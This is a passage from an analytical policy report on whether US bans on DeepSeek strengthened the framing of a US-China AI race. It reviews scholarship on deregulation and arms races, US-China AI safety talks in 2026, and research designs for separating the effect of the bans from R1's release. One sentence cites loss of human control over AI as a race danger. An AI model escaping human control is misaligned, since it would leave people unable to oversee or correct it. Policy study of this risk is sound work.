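Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether deregulation would help the United States win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He calls the belief that deregulation would help the "Regulation Sacrifice" and dates it to 2022, three years before R1. He tests three assumptions behind it: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent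 in 13 months. A government that gave up safeguards for a lead would soon lose the lead without getting the safeguards back.

Supporters of a race can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, since a shrinking lead may look like a reason to hurry. Whether Abiri is right depends mostly on how much regulation slows developers down. He cites companies that found clear rules helpful and research on environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

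Rendall and colleagues use theories of war and arms races to identify three dangers in a race to AGI: the United States might lose, the competition might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They judge that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so American efforts to win a race could provoke China into one. Their argument is a reason to care whether the bans strengthened the race framing, but it is not evidence that they did.

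*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that scholars tend not to regard overall AI competition as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They accept that military uses of AI could lead to one. The Pentagon's strategy uses the term "AI arms race" in this narrower, military sense, but politicians often apply it to chatbots.

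None of these works appears to measure whether the DeepSeek bans changed anyone's view of AI policy.

### Contacts between the two governments on AI safety

Official US talks with China on AI safety have expanded since the bans, which suggests that the bans did not make AI mainly a matter of rivalry. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".

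Homeland Security had issued its order against DeepSeek two months earlier but had not yet published it. The secrecy may have prevented an argument at the summit, although Beijing may well have learned of the case from DeepSeek and gone ahead with the summit anyway.

Publication on October 20 was a better test. Three weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would go ahead in Shenzhen despite China's protests over the ban. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times article republished by ChinaTechNews.com. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*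 (2026).

These are modest steps. CBS News wrote that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, and Trump said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar disagreement in November. Trump's concern for leadership seems to limit the talks more than the ban on DeepSeek does.

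Race framing has also caused problems in less official settings. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In 2026, conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists on a panel about international cooperation on AI. In Transformer's account, neither incident involved the DeepSeek bans.

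The removal order could still obstruct cooperation in practice. CAISI may need permission to run DeepSeek's models, which would complicate any attempt by the two governments to try their testing methods on the same models.

### How to separate the bans from R1

The first bans came within days of R1's release, so nobody can tell the effects of the two apart by looking at what officials said in early 2025. Later events offer better comparisons.

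| Comparison | What to expect if the bans strengthened race framing | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' language before and after the order became public in October 2026 | More talk of a race afterward | No count appears to exist |
| DeepSeek and Chinese models that no agency had singled out | Less alarm about the others | Moonshot's Kimi alarmed officials in 2026 without a ban of its own |
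| States with and without bans | More opposition to AI regulation in states with bans | No study appears to exist |
| A survey that tells some people about R1 and others about R1 and the bans | More support for speed among those who read about the bans | Nobody appears to have run one |
| Drafts of the Action Plan and the Pentagon's strategy | References to the bans or the committee's report | The drafts are not public |

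The October order is the most useful of these events for testing whether the bans strengthened the race argument. It became public 21 months after R1's release, so its effect is easier to separate from the reaction to the model. A researcher could count references to a race in speeches, hearings and bills in the weeks before and after October 19, when reporters learned of the order. However, the Shenzhen summit and the midterm elections followed within a month, and either could have changed how officials talked about China.

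The Kimi comparison counts somewhat against the causal argument. A strong Chinese model seems to be enough to alarm officials in Washington without a ban, although the earlier treatment of DeepSeek may have prepared them to react that way.

Comparing states would be difficult because a governor who bans DeepSeek may already distrust China or dislike regulation, so a difference between states could have existed before the bans. Researchers would need to compare how legislators in each state voted and spoke before and after the bans. A survey that assigns people to groups at random avoids this problem, but it would measure what the public thinks after reading a paragraph, which may be quite different from what persuades a Pentagon official or a committee chairman.
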